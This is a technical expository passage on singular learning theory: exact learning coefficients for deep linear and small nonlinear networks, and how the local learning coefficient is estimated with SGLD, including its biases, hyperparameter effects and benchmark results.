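A measure of a network's complexity should not depend on the coordinates used to describe the network. If a change of variables is smooth, has a smooth inverse and preserves the loss, then near w* it stretches volume by a factor between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. The new low-loss volume therefore lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε). This can change the constant in the volume law but not the exponent or the multiplicity.

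Rescaling the parameters can change the low-loss volume at a fixed tolerance without changing the LLC. Consider y = abx + noise with true function y = x. The rescaling (a, b) → (10a, b/10) takes the parameters (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) and leaves the function unchanged. If the inputs have variance 1, the trace of the Hessian is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. Within a ball of radius 0.05 around each point, the low-loss area is about seven times smaller at the second. But both areas scale as √ε as the tolerance ε shrinks, so the LLC is 1/2 at both points. ReLU networks have a similar rescaling symmetry, which Lau and colleagues cite as the reason Hessian-based measures lost credibility.

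Invariance under a change of parameters requires the inverse to be smooth. Substituting w = u³, whose inverse has infinite slope at zero, turns the loss w² into u⁶ and lowers the coefficient from 1/2 to 1/6. The LLC therefore depends on how an architecture maps parameters to functions.

### Deep linear networks

In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of linear networks of any depth. It applies when the true function is a linear map that the network can represent, observed with Gaussian noise. The formula depends only on the width of each layer, including the input and output layers, and the rank r of the true matrix. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* restates it.

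1. Take half the number of free parameters in a rank-r matrix of the right size, which is ½(r(H_in + H_out) − r²), where H_in and H_out are the input and output widths.
2. Subtract r from every layer's width to get its spare width. If any layer has no spare width, the value from step 1 is the answer.
3. Otherwise, pick out a group of ℓ + 1 layers with the smallest spare widths. Let S be the sum of their spare widths. The group is the right one if S/ℓ is at least as large as every spare width inside it and smaller than every one outside.
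4. Add S²/(4ℓ), subtract a quarter of the sum of the squared spare widths in the group, and add q(ℓ − q)/(4ℓ), where q is the remainder when S is divided by ℓ. The multiplicity is q(ℓ − q) + 1.

One example is a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, y = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) + noise, where the true function is zero. Step 1 gives zero. The spare widths are 2, 1 and 1, and all three layers belong to the group, since S = 4, ℓ = 2 and S/ℓ = 2. The coefficient is 16/8 − 6/4 = 1/2. Dividing S by ℓ leaves no remainder, so the multiplicity is 1.

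For independent inputs of variance 1, the excess loss is ½a²(b₁² + b₂²). The factor a² has coefficient 1/2, and b₁² + b₂² has coefficient 1. By the rule for products, the coefficient of the excess loss is the smaller of the two, 1/2.

Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, but in this example the LLC varies between global minima. It is 1/2 where a = 0 and the b's are not both zero, and 1 where both b's are zero and a is not. Lau and colleagues use the formula as a benchmark for estimates made at randomly chosen global minima. They do not expect the LLCs of those minima to differ much, but say they are not certain.

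Adding layers lowers the coefficient, even though it adds parameters. When all layers have width 100 and the true function is zero, Aoyagi's formula gives 5,000 for one weight matrix, 3,750 for two and 2,750 for ten. For the same three networks, half the parameter count is 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. Lau and colleagues find the same downward trend in randomly generated networks with between 2 and 800 hidden layers.

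### Exact values beyond linear networks

For nonlinear networks, most general results are bounds. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives one for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation such as swish. When the true function is zero, twice the bound is the number of terms in the activation's power series that can be taken, lowest order first, before their orders add up to more than the number of weights going into the hidden units. This count can include a fraction of a term, and it cannot exceed the number of weights coming out of the hidden units.

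With one input, two hidden swish units and one output, the budget is 2. The first-order term uses 1, and the remaining 1 covers half of the second-order term. The bound is therefore (1 + 0.5)/2 = 3/4, compared with 2 for a regular model with four parameters. Kurumadani's bound agrees with known exact values for networks with one input, but it can be too high for networks with more inputs.

For models with two parameters, the exact algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues plots each monomial x^p y^q in the excess loss as the point (p, q) and adds the quadrant above and to the right of it. The convex hull of all these quadrants is called the Newton polygon. The diagonal p = q enters the polygon at some point (δ, δ), and in suitable coordinates the coefficient is 1/δ. For w₁²w₂⁴, the only plotted point is (2, 4), so the diagonal enters at (4, 4) and the coefficient is 1/4, as before.

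The polygon gives the wrong coefficient in unsuitable coordinates. For (x + y)², it gives δ = 1 and a coefficient of 1, but the correct coefficient is 1/2 because the function is quadratic in just one direction. The algorithm detects the problem from a repeated root in a polynomial attached to the polygon's edge. It then replaces y with y − x, which turns the function into y² and gives δ = 2 and the correct coefficient.

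Some functions need infinitely many such substitutions, so earlier methods could run forever on them. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x substitutions suffice, where d_x and d_y are the degrees in x and y. If the coordinates are still unsuitable by then, the coefficient is 1 divided by the multiplicity of the repeated root.

The algorithm has been applied to networks that square their activations and repeat one 2 × 2 weight matrix, whose entries depend on two parameters. At the origin, the coefficients for one to five layers were 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. The algorithm requires the excess loss to be equivalent to a polynomial, which is not true of neural networks in general. In larger networks that meet this requirement, it can still give the exact coefficient for any two weights with the rest frozen, and estimates can be checked against that value.

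## How the local learning coefficient is estimated

In the free energy formula for a ball around w*, the LLC is the coefficient of log n. Subtracting n L_n(w*) from the ball's free energy and dividing by log n therefore approximates the LLC. Lau and colleagues call this the idealised estimator. It isn't practical, because computing the free energy requires an integral over as many dimensions as the network has parameters. Draws from a sampler make averages over a distribution easy to compute, but its normalising constant, which is this integral, remains hard to compute. The practical estimator uses a theorem that replaces the integral with an average.

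### The average loss equals the free energy at one temperature

Watanabe starts from the free energy at inverse temperature β:

F_n(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ L_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

This is zero at β = 0, since the prior integrates to 1, and it is the ordinary free energy F_n at β = 1. Its derivative is

F_n′(β) = E^β[n L_n(w)],

the average of n L_n over the tempered posterior. Integrating from 0 to 1 shows that F_n is the mean of these averages over all β in between. One could compute it by sampling at many temperatures, but the cost would be huge.

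The second derivative is minus the variance of n L_n under the tempered posterior, so the average loss falls steadily as β rises and equals its mean value exactly once. At that β, which Watanabe calls the optimal inverse temperature β*, the average of n L_n equals the free energy. This is true for any number of examples, provided L_n is not constant.

For a single parameter with excess loss w², no sampling noise and a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the average of n w² at inverse temperature β is 1/(2β). The free energy exceeds n L_n(w₀) by ½ log n + 0.12. The average equals this excess when β = 1/(log n + 0.24). For a million examples, this β is 0.0711, close to 1/log n, which is 0.0724. A prior ten times as wide lowers the exact β to 0.054, because the free energy's constant term depends on the prior.

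### Why 1/log n

The volume law explains the choice of β = 1/log n. Near the best parameters, the density of parameters with excess loss K is proportional to K^(λ−1), up to logarithmic factors. The tempered posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβK). The quantity nβK then follows a gamma distribution with mean λ, so the average of nK is λ/β. At β = 1/log n, this average equals λ log n, the term in the free energy formula.

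A small β also weakens the sampling noise. With t = nβK, the exponent is −t + √(βt) ξ_n, where ξ_n is the same random function as before. At β = 1 the noise is as large as the signal, but it fades as β goes to zero. For β = β₀/log n, with β₀ a positive constant, Watanabe proves that

E^β[n L_n(w)] = n L_n(w₀) + λ/β + U_n √(λ/(2β)) + O_P(1).

The random variable U_n has mean zero and approaches a Gaussian under the usual conditions, including relatively finite variance. In some models, including every regular one, U_n is exactly zero because the noise has opposite signs on the two sides of the minimum and cancels. The noise also cancels for the excess loss a²b², but generally not for w₁²w₂⁴.

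One can estimate λ without knowing L_n(w₀) by using two temperatures. Subtracting the average of n L_n at β₂ from the average at β₁ cancels the unknown term, and dividing the result by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂ gives an estimate of λ. Watanabe tested this on 100 datasets of 500 examples each, from a linear network with six inputs, six outputs and a true matrix of rank 3. With 3, 4, 5 and 6 hidden units, his estimates averaged 13.44, 14.69, 15.74 and 16.53, compared with exact coefficients of 13.5, 15, 16 and 17.

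He attributes the shortfall to terms smaller than log n. When m = 2, as it is for 4 and 6 hidden units, these include the multiplicity term, which can matter even with far more data. For example, if K = a²b² with a and b each between −1 and 1, then with a million examples and β = 1/log n, the average of nβK is about 0.42, although λ = 1/2.

### The estimator and its guarantee

Multiplying the theorem's formula by β and restricting everything to a ball around w* gives the LLC estimator:

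λ̂(w*) = nβ (E^β[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The estimator measures how much higher the loss is, on average, for parameters sampled from the tempered posterior near w* than at w* itself. A small difference means that many nearby parameters fit almost as well as w*.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, restate Watanabe's theorem as a guarantee for this estimator. Under the same conditions as the local free energy formula, and with β = β₀/log n, the estimator is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its average over datasets approaches λ(w*) as n grows. If w* also reproduces the true distribution, then

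Var(λ̂) ≤ λ(w*) β₀ / (2 log n) + smaller terms.

For an LLC of 1,000, a million examples and β₀ = 1, the leading term gives a standard deviation of at most 6, or 0.6% of the LLC. For an LLC of 1/4, it gives 0.095, or 38%. This variation comes from the choice of training examples, so it would remain even with a perfect sampler. It shrinks slowly with more data because the variance falls only as 1/log n.

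The estimates that researchers compute on real networks depart from the conditions of this theorem in several places.

### A Gaussian instead of a ball

It is awkward to keep a sampler inside a small ball in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample from the whole parameter space with a Gaussian pull towards w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The localisation strength γ replaces the radius, but no value of γ puts a hard limit on how far the parameters can move from w*. In many dimensions, even a strong pull towards w* allows them to end up far away. For one transformer with 3.36 million parameters, Lau and colleagues set γ = 100. If the loss were completely flat, the draws would come from a Gaussian centred on w* and would typically lie at a distance of about 183 from it.

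Lau and colleagues say that Watanabe's proof carries over to the localised average, but with a coefficient λ̃ that might differ from the LLC. They conjecture that λ̃ = λ(w*) under suitable conditions on γ. Their experiments agree with this, but they leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the same Gaussian and acknowledge that it takes their experiments outside the theory. They think that identifying the region a sampler effectively explores is central to explaining why the method works.

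A fixed γ is not enough in general to keep the sampling near w*. Like any Gaussian prior, the pull toward w* changes only the constant term of the free energy, so as n grows, a more degenerate minimum will eventually dominate, however far it is from w*.

The earlier loss b²a⁴ is an example of this. The LLC is 1/2 at the point b = 0, a = 1/2, and 1/4 on the line a = 0. With a million examples, β = 1/log n and L in place of L_n, the Gaussian-localised estimate at this point is about 0.24 for γ = 1 and 0.48 for γ = 100. With γ = 1, the pull towards the point is weak enough that the draws gather near a = 0, so the estimate is for the wrong minimum. With γ = 100, this would happen only at roughly 10²³ examples.

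### The trained parameter and the reused data

In practice, the trained parameter ŵ replaces the unknown minimum w*, both as the centre of the Gaussian and in the term L_n(w*).

In a regular model, if ŵ minimises the training loss, the average of n L_n is close to n L_n(ŵ) + d/(2β). Subtracting n L_n(ŵ) and multiplying by β therefore gives d/2, the correct value. If the model contains the truth, subtracting the loss at the true minimum instead gives (1 − β)d/2 on average, which is 7% too low with a million examples.

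Watanabe warns against the same replacement in singular models, where the gap between n L_n(w₀) and the smallest value of n L_n is much larger than d/2. Under his assumptions the gap stays bounded as n grows, so its effect on the estimate, β times the gap, goes to zero. A network that memorises its training set may be far from that limit. If it has 50,000 training examples and its average loss on them is 0.1 below the loss at the nearby population minimum, using the trained parameter's loss as the baseline adds 0.1nβ, or about 460, to the estimate.

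The estimator also uses the data twice, first to find ŵ and then to measure how the loss rises around it. Lau and colleagues raise this as a concern. In deep linear networks, they compared estimates at the true parameter with estimates at a parameter found by SGD and saw no adverse effect. But they generated the labels without noise, so the training loss and the population loss were both zero at the true function. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about networks that fit noise in their labels.

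### Minibatches and the SGLD update

An exact sampler would compute the loss over the whole dataset at every step. SGLD uses a minibatch instead. Its update is

w ← w − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε z,

where ε is now the step size and z is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The first term in the bracket lowers the loss, the second pulls the parameters back towards w*, and z keeps them moving. Apart from the pull and the added noise, this is an SGD step with learning rate εnβ/2.

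Lau and colleagues' algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Set β = 1/log n and start at w = w*.
2. Draw a minibatch and record its average loss at the current w.
3. Apply the SGLD update with the same minibatch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of steps, and discard the early losses, recorded while the average was still rising.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

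Step 2 requires no extra computation, because the gradient calculation already produces the minibatch loss. In most of their experiments, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of the run.

For the baseline L_n(w*), their algorithm uses the whole dataset. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the loss on the first minibatch. This saves a pass through the data but can add a large error, since the formula multiplies the baseline by nβ. With their million examples and batches of 500, a standard deviation of 1 in the loss between examples would give the estimate a standard deviation of about 3,200. Averaging over the run reduces the noise from the later minibatch losses but not from the baseline, which is a single draw.

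SGLD samples the intended distribution in the limit where the step size goes to zero and the run length goes to infinity. Furman and Lau point out that there is no formal guarantee of unbiased sampling at the step sizes and run lengths used in practice. A poorly tuned run can drift, diverge or stop too early.

### What the estimate counts when the loss is quadratic

If the loss around w* is exactly quadratic, the average has a closed form. Choose coordinates u_i along the principal directions of curvature, so that

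L_n(w) − L_n(w*) = ½ Σ h_i u_i².

The localised distribution is then a product of independent Gaussians, and u_i has variance 1/(nβh_i + γ). Averaging the loss and multiplying by nβ gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ).

Every direction with positive curvature, however small, adds ½ to the LLC. Such a direction adds exactly ¼ to the estimate if its curvature is γ/(nβ), almost ½ if its curvature is much larger, and almost nothing if its curvature is much smaller. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400, so γ/(nβ) is 0.000014 for γ = 1 and 0.0014 for γ = 100.

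| Curvature h | Contribution at γ = 1 | Contribution at γ = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 0.001 | 0.493 | 0.210 |
| 0.00001 | 0.210 | 0.004 |

Suppose a network has 1,000 directions with curvature 1, 10,000 with curvature 0.001 and 100,000 with curvature 0.00001. Its LLC is 55,500, but the estimate is about 26,400 at γ = 1 and 2,960 at γ = 100. More data would raise both estimates toward 55,500. The stronger pull makes the estimate undercount directions that belong to the right minimum, although too weak a pull lets it pick up a different minimum, as the loss b²a⁴ showed.

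The pull biases the estimate less in directions where the loss grows like u⁴. At γ = 100, such a direction contributes about 0.22 instead of the correct 0.25, because the typical displacement is small enough that the pull has little effect.

These figures assume the sampler has had time to spread out fully. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and about 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷ in their experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier. In a flat direction, the injected noise moves a weight by about 0.024 over that many steps, whereas the Gaussian would allow a standard deviation of 1. The short run therefore did more than γ to keep the sampler near w*.

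### Heat capacity and the choice of nβ

Furman and Lau also describe the learning coefficient as a low-temperature specific heat. In this analogy, n L_n is the energy of a physical system and T = 1/β is its temperature. The average energy is then n L_n(w*) + λT, apart from smaller terms. The heat capacity is the rate at which this average increases with temperature, which is λ.

The LLC estimator divides the rise in average energy from zero temperature to T by T. It therefore gives the average heat capacity over that range, which equals the LLC only if energy grows in proportion to temperature throughout the range. The two-temperature formula gives the average heat capacity between the two chosen temperatures.

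The SGLD update and the formula for λ̂ use n and β only as the product nβ, so Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode has a single setting for nβ. Some later papers fix this value by hand. Lau and colleagues had already chosen β loosely in their transformer experiment, using β = 1/log 100, where 100 is the training minibatch size rather than the number of examples.

The draws have an excess loss of about λ̂/(nβ), so fixing nβ sets the scale of loss tolerance at which the estimate measures volume growth. For the loss w⁴ + 0.001w², the LLC at zero is 1/2 because the curvature there is positive. Without any Gaussian pull, the estimate is 0.25 at nβ = 30, 0.29 at nβ = 72,400 and 0.50 at nβ = 10⁹. At nβ = 30, the draws spread so widely that the quadratic term makes almost no difference.

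If n grows while nβ stays fixed, L_n approaches L and the sampling noise disappears, but the estimate converges to its value at that nβ, not to the LLC. Estimates at the same nβ and γ can still show whether one network's loss is flatter than another's at that scale, but their absolute size depends heavily on nβ and γ. For the quadratic loss with 111,000 directions, at γ = 1, reducing nβ from 72,400 to 30 lowers the estimate from 26,400 to about 645.

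## Whether the sampler is accurate and how settings change the estimate

The closed form for a quadratic loss assumes exact draws from the localised distribution, which SGLD is not guaranteed to produce. Confidence in the LLC estimate therefore depends mainly on tests in models whose learning coefficients are known exactly.

### Why the convergence proofs do not apply

SGLD approximates, in discrete steps, the Langevin diffusion, a continuous random motion that in the long run spends time in each region in proportion to its probability under the target distribution. Most proofs that the discrete version converges assume that the gradient of the log probability is Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Such a gradient grows at most linearly with distance from the origin.

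Deep linear networks violate this assumption. A network with M layers multiplies its input by M weight matrices, so its output is a polynomial of degree M in the weights, and squaring the error doubles the degree. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that, for inputs from a continuous distribution, the empirical loss has degree exactly 2M with probability one. Its gradient has degree 2M − 1, so the gradient is linear only for a single layer. With ten layers, moving ten times as far from the origin can multiply the gradient by about 10¹⁹. A more general condition used in proofs specific to SGLD also fails for every M above 1.

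Hitchcock and Hoogland also collect results in which the discrete algorithm fails, even with gradients computed on the full dataset. Roberts and Tweedie (1996) found that it does not converge to the target for certain polynomial log probabilities with degenerate critical points. Mattingly and colleagues (2002) gave examples where it diverges at any step size. Hutzenthaler and colleagues (2011) proved that it diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

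The loss w⁴ shows how this happens. With a million examples, β = 1/log n and a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, the gradient part of each update replaces w with w − 0.029w³. Starting from 8, this gives −6.8, then 2.4, and w settles towards zero. Starting from 10, it gives −19, then 178, then −164,000. These updates diverge once w is more than about 8.3 from zero. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so an infinitely long run will eventually cross that threshold and diverge.

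Under the tempered posterior, though, w has a standard deviation of only about 0.035, so a run of any practical length stays far from the tipping point. SGLD can sample well near w* even when it fails as a global sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining this local success as an open theoretical problem. Confining the parameters to a bounded region might make the proofs hold, but their experiments don't do this.

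### Tests against known learning coefficients

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the learning coefficient. They drew the depth, layer widths and weights at random. With probability one half, they reduced each weight matrix to a random lower rank, so many solutions were highly degenerate. The inputs were uniform between −10 and 10, and the labels were the network's own outputs, without noise. In every run, they used batches of 500 and γ = 1, and kept only the last 10% of the losses.

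| Parameters (approx.) | Layers | Widths | Examples n | Step size | Steps | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
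| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates closely followed the exact values across all six sizes, both at the true parameter and at parameters that SGD found in 50,000 steps. There were fewer runs at the largest sizes, partly because computing resources were limited and partly because some chains diverged. The results at those sizes therefore describe only the chains that did not diverge.

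Furman and Lau, who reported the same test separately, presented it as the missing evidence that the method estimates the learning coefficient. Earlier tests against known values had covered only two-parameter models. They also stress that the settings need retuning for each model size. Larger networks need smaller steps to keep the sampler stable, and smaller steps require longer chains.

Hitchcock and Hoogland turned the test into a benchmark for five samplers. They drew 100 networks at each of four sizes, from 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and added Gaussian noise of variance 1/4 to the labels. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps with a million examples, batches of 500 and γ = 1, and the estimate again used only the last 10% of steps. Besides plain SGLD, they tried two samplers with momentum and two that adapt each parameter's step size using rules from the training algorithms RMSProp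 and Adam.

Each of the five samplers reached an average relative error near zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam versions stayed accurate over a wider range, and their errors varied less from network to network. This advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters than at the larger sizes. Both this benchmark and the one by Lau and colleagues show relative errors in plots, without giving an average.

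Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to Adam because its failures are easier to notice. Above a certain step size, RMSProp's estimates jump to orders of magnitude more than d/2, which no LLC can exceed. With Adam the errors grow gradually, so a user without a known value to compare against might not notice them.

The RMSProp version of SGLD keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides that parameter's step size by the square root of this average. It scales the drift and the variance of the injected noise by the same factor, so the target distribution stays approximately the same as long as the step sizes change slowly. Near a quadratic minimum, the typical gradient in a direction of curvature h is proportional to √h, so the step size is proportional to 1/√h. Plain SGLD explores that direction at a rate proportional to h, while the RMSProp version's rate is proportional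 to √h. If the parameters line up with the principal directions, curvatures that differ by a factor of 10,000 give rates that differ by a factor of only 100.

Some of the spread in this benchmark comes from the first-minibatch baseline described earlier. In a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the label noise in that baseline adds a standard deviation of about 36,000 to the estimate. If the true matrix has rank 500, the LLC is at least 375,000, so the baseline alone could cause a relative error of up to 10%.

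### From linear networks to transformers

The benchmark networks are linear, and they differ from a trained transformer in other ways too. The model contains the true distribution, so relatively finite variance holds automatically. Most of the tests start at an exact global minimum. Lau and colleagues use noiseless labels, so the gradient at the true parameter is zero for every example. Minibatch gradients therefore agree closely near that parameter, and these tests provide little evidence of how much harm noisy minibatches can do. Hitchcock and Hoogland use noisy labels, which makes their benchmark more realistic in this respect.

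Furman and Lau say that their result does not show that the sampler is accurate for nonlinear networks, and that settling this would require new mathematics for finding the exact values. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues offer their exact values for two-parameter models as a way to calibrate samplers.

Furman and Lau compared SGLD with another sampler, instead of an exact value, on a small ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty units and ten outputs. The labels were again noiseless. The other sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), computes gradients on the whole dataset and rejects some steps to correct for their finite length. The two estimates agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones. Both samplers used a step size of 10⁻⁵ and started from the same true parameter, so they could share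 any error caused by a short run.

For transformers, researchers can check whether estimates are consistent but not whether they are correct. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLC of one attention head in a four-layer transformer without feedforward layers, varying that head's weights and keeping the others fixed. With RMSProp, the curves over training were similar across a wider range of step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³ than with plain SGLD, and the loss had fewer spikes. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates for a two-layer transformer were stable across ten training runs. This stability is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a consistent error, which stopping the sampler too early can cause.

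A small study shows how easily an estimation error can be mistaken for a finding about geometry. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted polynomials with degrees from 1 to about 1,000, using 500 examples for each. His estimates fell below half the degree, and fell further when he narrowed the input interval. He suggests that narrowing the interval creates singularities because different coefficients can then give the same function.

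However, two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, so the model stays regular and its LLC is half the number of coefficients. The shortfall is therefore an estimation error. The curvature in the coefficient of x^k depends on the average of x^(2k), which for inputs uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 is about 0.0004 at k = 4 and 0.00000005 at k = 10. With 500 examples, β = 1/log n and his setting of γ = 1, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.01 to contribute half of its full amount to the estimate. According to the closed form for quadratic losses, the estimate then cannot exceed about 1.5 at any degree, although the LLC at degree 1,000 is 500.5.

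Lakkapragada came closer with a two-layer linear network that has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units. The exact value is 100r − 0.5r², and the corresponding terms of his fitted curve were 87.3r − 0.429r². The estimates had the right shape as r varied, but these terms were 11% to 13% too low at every r.

### How each setting changes the estimate

For one direction of a quadratic loss, the effects of step size and chain length have an exact formula. Let h be the curvature and a = nβh + γ the combined strength of the loss and the Gaussian pull. If a chain starts at w* and uses full-dataset gradients, the variance of its position after t steps is

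(1/a) × 1/(1 − εa/4) × [1 − (1 − εa/2)^(2t)].

The correct variance is 1/a, and the direction's contribution to the estimate is proportional to the variance. The factor 1/(1 − εa/4) arises because the steps have finite length, and the bracket arises because the sampler stops after a finite number of steps.

Larger step sizes raise the estimate, because the factor 1/(1 − εa/4) is above 1 for a stable chain. With nβ = 72,400, a step size of 10⁻⁵ makes the contribution from a direction with curvature 1 22% too large, and above 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ the chain diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole network. Steps that are too small lower the estimate, because the chain ends before it has spread out. Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting, and it is the only one that Hitchcock and Hoogland varied systematically.

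**Chain length.** A chain that stops too early gives an estimate that is too low, mostly because it has barely explored the flatter directions. The short ResNet18 chains described earlier, which used the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, are an example. At β = 1/log n, the last tenth of such a chain would capture 93% of the correct contribution from a direction with curvature 1, 23% at a curvature of 0.1, and less than 3% at 0.01.

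Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the recorded loss is flat, and they warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. They say extra steps don't reduce accuracy. But they also suggest shorter chains as one remedy when the sampler reaches points with lower loss than w*.

**Burn-in.** Including early losses lowers the estimate, because the chain starts at w*, where the loss is low. Suppose the gap between a direction's variance and its final value shrinks by a factor of e every 100 steps. Averaging the losses from all 1,000 steps of a chain would then give 90% of that direction's correct contribution, while averaging only the last 100 would give more than 99.9%. Discarding early losses does not correct for directions in which the chain is still spreading out when it ends.

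As the closed form showed, strong localisation keeps the sampler from moving far along flat directions, which lowers the estimate, but weak localisation lets it reach other minima. When sampling goes wrong, Lau and colleagues advise keeping the strength γ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size and lengthening the chain. However, they used γ = 100 for a transformer and for a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both benchmarks on deep linear networks fixed γ at 1, so they don't measure how sensitive the estimates are to γ.

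**The product nβ** sets the scale of loss at which the estimate measures volume, as in the earlier example of w⁴ + 0.001w². Raising nβ tenfold also makes the loss ten times as steep for the sampler, so the largest stable step is about a tenth as large. Both benchmarks used β = 1/log n, so their success may not carry over to experiments that fix nβ by hand at a much lower value.

**Batch size.** Minibatch sampling adds gradient noise to the injected noise, which raises the estimate. If the gradient in some direction has variance s² between examples and the batch size is m, this extra noise multiplies the variance of the sampled parameters in that direction by about 1 + ε(nβ)²s²/(4m). When the model reproduces the truth at w*, s² equals the curvature h there. At h = 1, nβ = 72,400 and a step size ε of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the parameter variance increases by 5% for batches of 500 and 82% for batches of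 32. The error from finite step length is below 0.1% in both cases, so a step size that is safe with full-dataset gradients may be too large with small batches.

### The acceptance-rate diagnostic

Lau and colleagues recommend a check on the step size that they take from MALA. After proposing a move from w to w′, MALA accepts it with probability

min(1, π(w′) q(w | w′) / [π(w) q(w′ | w)]),

where π is the target density and q(w′ | w) is the density with which the algorithm proposes w′ from w. If the steps followed the continuous motion exactly, the ratio would be 1. Larger steps make worse approximations, and the average acceptance probability falls. SGLD accepts every move, but one can still compute this probability on a fraction of the steps, for example one in twenty, and use it as a warning sign.

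They aim for an average acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower probability means that the steps are too large, so the step size should be decreased. If the probability is above 0.95, a larger step would save computing time. The preprint and Furman and Lau wrongly advise increasing the step size below this range and decreasing it above, although both texts' own explanation implies the opposite. The printed formula for q also follows a different convention from the SGLD update, so its step size has to be half of SGLD's.

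Suppose that the loss is quadratic, D directions share the same strength a, and the chain has converged. The average acceptance probability is then about 0.9 when εa is close to D^(−1/3). For a thousand directions, εa is 0.1 and finite step length inflates the estimate by about 2.5%. For a million, εa is 0.01 and the inflation is about 0.25%. Reaching the target of 0.9 therefore requires smaller steps in larger networks, which is consistent with the step sizes that Lau and colleagues needed.

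A chain can be too short even when its acceptance probability is good. As the step size goes to zero, the acceptance probability approaches 1, but the sampler hardly moves and the estimate approaches zero. The loss curve therefore has to be flat as well. The acceptance probability also applies only to one network at one parameter. Lau and colleagues tuned the settings once for each size of deep linear network, and a minority of the runs had low acceptance probabilities, which they say may indicate poor estimates.

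### Comparing checkpoints under one setting

Researchers who track the LLC estimate during training usually want to compare checkpoints, which is hard if the sampler is tuned separately for each one. In the ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues did one calibration run for each set of experiments and used the same settings for every checkpoint of every training run in the set. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

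Some chains diverged or gave negative estimates, and Lau and colleagues removed these by hand. They say such cases were rare and removing them only widened the error bars. Removing them is harmless if failures occur at random, but if failures cluster in one phase of training or at one learning rate, the chains that remain there are unrepresentative. A count of failures at each checkpoint would therefore be useful.

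Lau and colleagues find LLC estimates useful for comparing networks when only one factor varies, though they do not claim to know the true LLC of ResNet18. Many later authors take the same view, and the benchmark by Hitchcock and Hoogland gives it some support. For each sampler, they counted how often two estimates were in the same order as the two exact values. With the RMSProp and Adam versions, the order was mostly right even at step sizes too small for accurate estimates. An error that lowers all estimates by a similar proportion, as in Lakkapragada's linear networks, does not change their order.

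However, ordering the benchmark networks is easier than ordering checkpoints. At the largest size, the networks have 2 to 40 layers and widths from 500 to 3,000, so many pairs have very different learning coefficients. The coefficients of two neighbouring checkpoints may differ by only a few percent.

Estimates made with the same settings can also have different errors. Under the ResNet18 settings, a thousand directions with curvature 0.1 would add about 116 to the estimate. If further training raised their curvature to 1, they would add about 464, because the chain explores steeper directions faster. Their degeneracy would not change, and their true contribution to the LLC would be 500 in both cases.

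One of the main findings from Lau and colleagues' experiments is that higher learning rates give lower LLC estimates. Gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This limit is 400 at the lowest rate they used, 0.005, and 10 at the highest, 0.2. If higher learning rates reduce the curvature in many directions, not only the steepest, they could lower the estimate without lowering the LLC.

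Longer chains would help show whether the estimates at two checkpoints differ because one chain explores faster or because the degeneracy differs. If only the speed of exploration differs, the gap should shrink as both chains get longer. A difference in degeneracy should remain, and it should also persist when the step size, γ and nβ change. Hitchcock and Hoogland made this kind of comparison for their transformer, but varied only the step size.

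## Learning coefficients at points that are not local minima

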